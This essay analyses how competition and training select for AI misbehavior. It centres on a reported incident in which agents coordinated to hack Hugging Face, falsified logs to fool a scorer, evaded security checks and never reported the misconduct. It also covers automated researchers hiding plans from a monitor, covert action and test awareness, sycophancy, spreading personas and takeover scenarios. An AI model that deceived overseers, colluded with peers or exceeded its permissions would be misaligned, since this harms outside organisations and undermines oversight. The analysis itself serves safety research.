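A score-seeker and an influence-seeker might both break into a computer, so we can't tell from the break-in alone which one we have. We can learn more from what the agents did when gaining influence and improving their score required different actions.

One of the agents that coordinated work on the board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to break into, which would let them swap in easier versions. When a search found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, even though it had just gained a great deal of access. This suggests that it didn't want access for its own sake. Activity also fell more widely, but this is harder to interpret because many agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons the investigators couldn't determine.

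The agents' deception was also aimed mostly at the automated scorer. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed clear interest in tampering with the logs of their own actions, and in the cases the investigators saw, this was always to fool the scorer. The agents also tried to get around automatic security checks that blocked their next step, but they seldom reasoned about hiding from people, and the examples of such reasoning were weak. Developers would have been a greater threat than the scorer to a system that wanted lasting influence, because they can retrain it or shut it down.

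Even so, the agents sought power as a means. Two-thirds of the 100 new participants were interested in infrastructure or credentials, and many thought general capabilities would be useful to the group even when they had no clear plan for using them. This is what instrumental convergence predicts for an agent with a hard goal and few limits on how to pursue it. Apparently the goal didn't have to be long-term, since a high score on one test was enough. The power-seeking was also short-sighted, because the agents did things that were likely to get the model withdrawn, and OpenAI did withdraw it. That fits score-seeking better than the influence-seeking Christiano describes, where a system earns trust now to gain control later.

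The agents' generosity is harder to explain. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but might give the others useful information. An agent that cared only about its own score should have refused. Many of the volunteers believed they had nothing to lose, because they had already seen the flag and expected to fail for that reason. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But this doesn't explain every case. One agent set up a program to report on the scorer after the agent itself had stopped running, and described this as altruistic. Another dropped a similar plan after estimating a more than 10% chance that it would spoil the agent's own submission.

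Hendrycks predicted that closely related AI systems would favor one another over people, and these agents did. His explanation was kin selection, which would require a history in which agents that helped their relatives left more copies. The published accounts contain no evidence of such a history. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI let agents delegate work and communicate with one another in some, though not most, of its training. An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that this might explain why agents took orders from the board. The agents could have learned a habit that was useful in approved teamwork and kept it when they worked together without approval.

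Pursuing a score was still dangerous to outsiders. Of 533 agents active during the attack that had been on the board for at least four hours before it, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered reporting the misconduct to people, and none tried to. This is discouraging for plans to have AI systems watch other AI systems, at least when the watchers are copies of the systems they watch and can talk to them.

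On balance, score-seeking explains the incident better than influence-seeking does. Mallen's honest test, which truthfully offers a model a high reward for bad behavior, would be a more direct way to decide between the two explanations. For now, nobody can run it on the research model, which did most of the work in the incident. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted that model, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

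### Where the behavior came from

The investigation at OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training, and METR has called for inquiries that would. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these inquiries would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether it had emerged suddenly.

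OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models in May and June 2026, and one of these models later drove the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents had been using improvised message boards in training since May. The company's technical report also found that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If so, this bears directly on the claim that training rewards unwanted behavior, or at least doesn't penalize it. But it is evidence that training rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, which is different from rewarding them for gaining lasting control. We would also need to know how often this happened, and how similar models behaved when trained in environments without such flaws.

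Agents were already leaving messages for one another in late June. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the system that held those messages, which erased them all. Two days later, new agents had built two more message boards, and the agent that founded the more popular one didn't know that the other existed. Deleting the messages hadn't removed the tendency to leave them, presumably because it was part of the policy that the agents shared. This resembles Hendrycks' fitness convergence, in which separate lineages develop the same useful trait, but it is weaker evidence because most of these agents were copies of a single model, so we would expect them to have similar ideas.

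Other practices spread by imitation. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. A few hours later, a second agent independently had the same idea, and the practice caught on. A later agent copied a mailbox it had seen and received 124 entries in its own. Methods of falsifying records spread in much the same way and reached about 7% of the agents in the investigators' data. An agent that was running out of time passed its notes to another with the same task and more time left, and that agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. After the period the investigators studied, a new group of agents found the board and began signing messages with a method earlier agents had invented.

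This case met all three of Lewontin's conditions: the practices varied, later agents inherited them, and some spread further than others. This happened without retraining, so it is a small example of the cultural evolution that Mallen expects once AI systems communicate better. However, it lasted only days, and the agents mostly passed on techniques. They were already trying to pass the test when they arrived, and they found better methods on the board. A board that spread an aim its users didn't already have would be more worrying.

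### Can training remove it?

Several experiments have reduced unwanted behavior by training against it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an automated agent that fine-tunes language models to correct their failures. It made models less likely to flatter users, show political bias or give in to certain attempts to bypass their safeguards. None of these behaviors is influence-seeking, but a larger study in August included both power-seeking and reward hacking.

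In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used copies of Claude Opus 4.8 as researchers. Each group of five worked on one of ten failures. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and improved them for up to 48 hours. Methods could train the model for only about half an hour on one processor and couldn't copy a stronger model's behavior.

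The study measured success on each test as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half of its gap (0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5). For each failure, the researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which favors improving on all of them. With two tests, closing half of each gap gives 0.5, closing 80% of one and 20% of the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and making no progress on one gives zero. This made it hard to succeed by learning the quirks of a single test. When the automated researchers had only one test to improve on, their results did not generalize.

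The power-seeking experiments used a version of Llama with about three billion parameters. The tests included InstrumentalEval and text adventure games in which a player can gain power or cause harm. Nearly all the methods trained the model to prefer one kind of answer over another. The best method made the model safer on games that the automated researchers had never seen. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test that the automated researchers didn't know about. The improvements also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

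Anthropic, which ran the program behind the study, reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison was unequal because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Comparing each model before and after training matters more for the argument about selection, and it shows that training can greatly reduce behavior that people can measure.

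A similar approach worked on a far more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's score on automated behavior audits to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. This counts against the idea that removal fails as soon as a model becomes sophisticated, though the correcting model was almost as capable as the one it corrected.

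These tests were much easier than the situation the agents in the Hugging Face attack faced. Most of the models were too small to plan for lasting influence. The main audits of the open models were conversations of at most five turns, whereas the hacking agents worked for days, many of them on tasks they couldn't complete honestly. A habit that appears only after a day of failure would not show up in five turns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may appear only in long-running work and others may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

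The automated researchers sometimes cheated as well. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these, a researcher had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, which is reassuring, but Christiano's concern about automated immune systems is the cheating that a monitor misses.

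Some evidence comes from models in everyday use. After its models attacked outside organizations during flawed security tests, Anthropic investigated but could not identify a single cause. It found that a tendency it calls biased reasoning had declined from one production model to the next. It hypothesizes that changes in its training environments caused the decline. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe, and it has since added a test that gives an agent a hacking task with no permitted solution.

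A good result can also be misleading if the model knows it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert action, and the rate of covert action in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models behaved better when they believed they were being tested, so part of the improvement may have come from recognizing the tests. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any method that made a model more aware of being tested.

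The biggest gap in this evidence is that Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers use to make agents more capable. There is some reason to doubt that they would. In all ten main experiments, the corrected model was worse at following detailed instructions, by as much as 12 points out of 100, although each drop was within the margin of error. If a correction does make a model slightly worse at its work, later training that rewards only the work would tend to undo the correction. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a corrected model further, one on tasks with known scoring flaws and the other on the same tasks with the flaws repaired. If power-seeking or cheating returned only in the first copy, rewards from the flawed scoring would be the likely cause.

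## What does competition among firms and products select for?

If a correction makes a model slightly worse at its work, customers may move to a rival, and the developer may then drop the correction. Some researchers think this kind of competitive pressure could take control away from people even if no AI system ever sought influence. In their accounts, selection acts mainly on companies and institutions.

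### Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave one such account in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that several powerful companies, countries or AI systems exist at once. His main story goes roughly like this:

1. Companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and soon they let it manage their staff directly.
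2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
3. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another. Together they can mine, build and manufacture without any outside help, forming what Critch calls a production web.
4. Regulators can't follow what these companies are doing. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove in court that the companies cause harm.
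5. People eventually realize that the companies' aims conflict with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
6. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but the production web moves to countries with looser rules, and the stricter countries relax theirs or fall behind. All versions end the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone can lead and a person who stops to look at something will hurry to catch up.

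Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, commented as tkgilbert that such processes are easier to explain by the structure of a market than by what particular firms do. This means asking, for example, whether there are monopolies or unions and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

Competition selects for companies that replace their human managers with AI, because they take business from companies that don't. This way of running a company therefore spreads. In Christiano's story, some AI systems seek influence and behave well until they can keep it. Critch's story can begin without any such system, since each manager who installs the AI is only trying to keep up with competitors. Because the pressure comes from competition, fixing one company or one AI system may achieve little. Critch recommends building AI systems that strongly prefer not to push people aside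 and reducing the competitive pressure.

### Would obedient AI prevent this?

Christiano replied under the post that competition explains why companies would produce and invest a lot, but not why their owners would get nothing. If a company's AI served its shareholders, it would hand over the proceeds when they asked and tell the board if people were about to run out of food.

Critch answered with the example of an automated chief executive that meets its board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without meeting first. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards can't reach an agreement. Christiano thought a system that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example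 of misaligned AI.

Part of this disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns that tiny shortfalls can multiply. If each decision preserved 99.99% of a company's alignment with its owners, about 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions and almost nothing after a million. But shortfalls multiply like this only if nobody corrects them, so the calculation depends on whether the boards stop checking.

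Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting people. Neither had measurements, but Christiano thought the gain was tiny. He estimated that if people save 99% of their income on average and he saves only 95%, his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the fall is only about a third, which strengthens his point. Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but he expected neglect to bring a larger advantage early on, while companies were racing to automate.

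Carl Shulman added that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China account for roughly 40% of the world economy. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn these countries' leaders that they were about to die, and that this handful of powers could force a slowdown. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans went extinct. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at no more than about 3%.

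Christiano and Shulman seem to be right that the end of the story still requires misaligned AI, because factories can hold out against their own shareholders and governments only if the machines disobey them. Critch's example of the boards is more convincing as an account of how people might stop supervising AI in the first place, since that could happen without any system disobeying.

### Gradual disempowerment

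*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument from companies to culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, boycott and strike, but more because the systems need people in order to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which has given even some autocratic governments a reason to educate people and extend their rights.

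AI could remove this need. If AI does most of the work, households lose their main source of income, and companies have less reason to make what households want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Changes in one system also make another harder to repair. For example, voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, while companies that profit from automation spend part of their growing wealth lobbying against those protections.

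Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these more profitably. Neither outcome requires AI systems to seek power or coordinate a betrayal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts this account with Christiano's story on that point.

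One critic, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that this is a separate risk. The critic argues that the versions they have heard depend crucially on misaligned AI, leave some humans in charge of the rest, or are less plausible than an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup. The critic partly exempts a version with moderately misaligned AI that doesn't seek power, and compares it to Part I of Christiano's essay. A defender of the paper replied that the convincing versions work even if AI systems do what their developers want and approve of.

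The dispute depends partly on whether a company that keeps its AI aligned with people loses business once or continually. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the more careful one loses 10% of its business by keeping its AI aligned. If this happens once, its share of their combined business falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there. If it happens in every round of competition, its share falls to about 11% after 20 rounds. Competition seriously threatens safety only if the loss recurs or a one-time loss is very large.

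*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether protections for people would last once AI no longer needed people. In the model, AI loses something by breaking these protections, and they may fail if that loss becomes small compared with what AI can produce. Laws could still protect people after that, but they would have to be enforced either by another AI that cared about humans or by a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' view of how much people's usefulness protects them now and their critic's view of how much alignment would matter later.

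The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He borrows from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it might fail. They expect those who resist the pressure to automate to lose out to those who don't.

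*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI systems would remove a limit on which ideologies survive if they could create and spread ideas by themselves. Ideas have always needed living, working people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

These accounts assume that competition rewards behavior people wouldn't choose. El and Zou (2025) tested a small part of this assumption in *Moloch's Bargain*. The paper's title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone with a system they hate.

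The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. In the sales task, for example, a model wrote two pitches for the same product. A third model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. The researchers then trained the model that wrote the pitches on the one most customers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They had told the models to stay truthful.

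The table gives the results for text feedback. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of the time.

| Task | Model | Wins against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
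| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior also became more common. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate.

The abstract makes the results look more dramatic than the table does. It reports that disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, which is correct for Qwen but means an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. It also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method with the larger sales gain raised deception by only 5.7%. The "increase in sales" is a higher rate of winning comparisons and involved no actual purchases.

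It is also unclear whether the customers were selecting for deception, in Sober's sense. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by more than half, but it won almost exactly as often as before, so the extra deception can't have helped it much. Training may have taught the model to write more specific pitches, and some of the details were false. Researchers could test whether customers favor deception by writing pairs of pitches that differ only in whether one claim is true, then seeing which ones customers choose.

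El and Zou checked whether real people shared the simulated customers' taste. People chose the trained Llama's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This shows that the trained model's pitches were more appealing, but not that people would accept the false ones if they knew they were false. Real buyers can look up a product, return it or warn others, and real companies can face lawsuits. El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might penalize invented claims.

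The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience. When they replaced the biographies with facts such as age and income, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

The experiment supports the claim that a market can reward a system without penalizing its unwanted traits. It provides little evidence about influence-seeking, since the models gained only further training by winning. A developer did block this kind of selection in one case, when OpenAI's checks rejected the researchers' attempt to train a model on the election task through its service. The researchers found no similar restriction on training for sales or attention.

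### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it the same month. According to a forum post, *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, the safety team had flagged the problem before release, but test users came back more often and OpenAI released the update anyway. The post is a weak source for what happened inside the company. If it is right, a measure of repeat use favored flattery, and OpenAI corrected the mistake only after the public had the model.

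In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Many users objected under the hashtag #keep4o. Some had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and they called its successors cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that the severe backlash led OpenAI to temporarily restore GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI later announced that outside developers would lose access to the model in February 2026.

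Attachment probably kept GPT-4o available for longer. In a comment collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user called the old model a friend of the heart and wrote of crying all morning. But other users complained that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself, which is an ordinary reason to want an old product back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the movement's posts by theme. Of the roughly 57,400 that could be sorted, about 30% concerned experiences with GPT-4o or trust in OpenAI, 11% concerned collective action, and 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. These figures count posts rather than people, and they don't show which complaints changed OpenAI's mind.

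Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, so the model didn't need any wish to survive. This is close to Hendrycks' example of a family that can't bear to delete an AI imitating a dead relative. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considered such attachment a safety problem in itself, since a model that is good at emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. People could become attached to a dangerous model in the same way. This complicates Jedlička's point about resistance, because people may organize to keep an AI system as well as to restrict one.

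Keeping one model in use longer isn't enough for selection over many generations, because later models would also have to inherit whatever made people attached. The complaints about cold successors suggest that this didn't happen at first, though a company that read them might make its next model warmer. Attachment also hasn't always stopped companies from changing their products. In 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and some users experienced this as the death of their companion, according to research discussed in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026).

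A better test would compare models that are equally capable and popular but differ in warmth. If companies kept the warmer ones longer after announcing their retirement, attachment would be the likely reason.

### Personas that users pass on

Users can also spread a way of behaving from one chatbot to another. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts to learn what some chatbots were getting people to do. She found people posting on behalf of AI characters that claimed to be sentient and often wrote about spirals. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, another version of her findings, calls these beliefs quasi-religious. According to Lopez, the characters convinced users to do things that served certain interests, including "awakening" more similar characters. She thought most cases were parasitic, but many were fairly harmless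 and few involved psychosis.

A chatbot character spreads without anyone retraining a model if its text persuades users to post it and those posts cause other chatbots to adopt the character. The characters best at persuading users to post would become more common. This would select for a kind of influence, though the character may be only a pattern in text.

A commenter on *the rise of parasitic ai* doubted that "parasitic" was the right word, because the users may believe they are helping sentient beings in trouble, which would make their behavior misguided altruism. That would change how we judge the users, but it wouldn't stop the characters from spreading. *Persona Parasitology* addresses the more useful question of what the comparison with parasites predicts.

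The evidence so far is mostly observational. Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, so her search doesn't show how common it is among all users. Similar characters could also appear independently, because many people are talking to copies of the same model. To test whether the characters are inherited, researchers could give new chatbots either a text that users have been spreading or an ordinary text of the same length. If only the spreading text produced the character, and the character then wrote texts that produced it in other chatbots, it would be spreading by inheritance.

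Kulveit and colleagues discuss the earlier case of Sydney, a volatile and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behavior in models from other companies. But the character is still rare in ordinary use because AI companies usually modify their public models to prevent such behavior, so developers' choices have so far mattered more than the character's ability to spread.

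### Pledges, pauses and a withheld model

Developers also choose which safety rules to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as the news site Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. This resembles Critch's story of the boards, in which each company gives up a safeguard because the others might not keep theirs. The policy's reference to competitors shows that competition mattered.

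The change is good evidence that competition can weaken a promise. It is weaker evidence about competition's effect on behavior, because nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise once a pause became expensive. The new policy could still lead to a pause if Anthropic were far ahead. But it no longer requires one in a close race, when developers are most tempted to neglect safety.

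OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence in the other direction. The model, planned for October, wrote better than its predecessors and handled long tasks better without human help. But according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting, it also misled users more often in tests, for example about which actions it had taken. It sometimes started tasks without permission, and it tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model didn't fully meet the company's standard.

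OpenAI therefore gave up a more capable product because of how it behaved, which is evidence against the idea that competition always forces companies to release whatever performs best. It also acted earlier than it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which it withdrew only after release. However, OpenAI was already investigating several safety incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, so another failure could have been unusually damaging. Companies may be less careful when nobody is paying attention. The faults could also have put customers off, since few people want an assistant that lies about what it has done. A harder test would be a fault that makes a product more attractive to buyers but harms someone else.

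OpenAI withheld this version of the model, but InfoCity reports that the company plans to train its base further with reinforcement learning and use it to build new models in the GPT-6 series. Those models could have the same faults unless the new training removes the causes, which OpenAI says it will study.

In September, OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models, though the pause didn't cover GPT-6.1 Astra. As of October 7, 2026, the pause was less than two weeks old, too recent to show whether OpenAI would maintain it as rivals released better models. A company may lose little from a short delay, as with the one-time loss in the earlier example. But if every new model requires a long delay that rivals avoid, the losses will add up and increase the pressure to abandon pauses.
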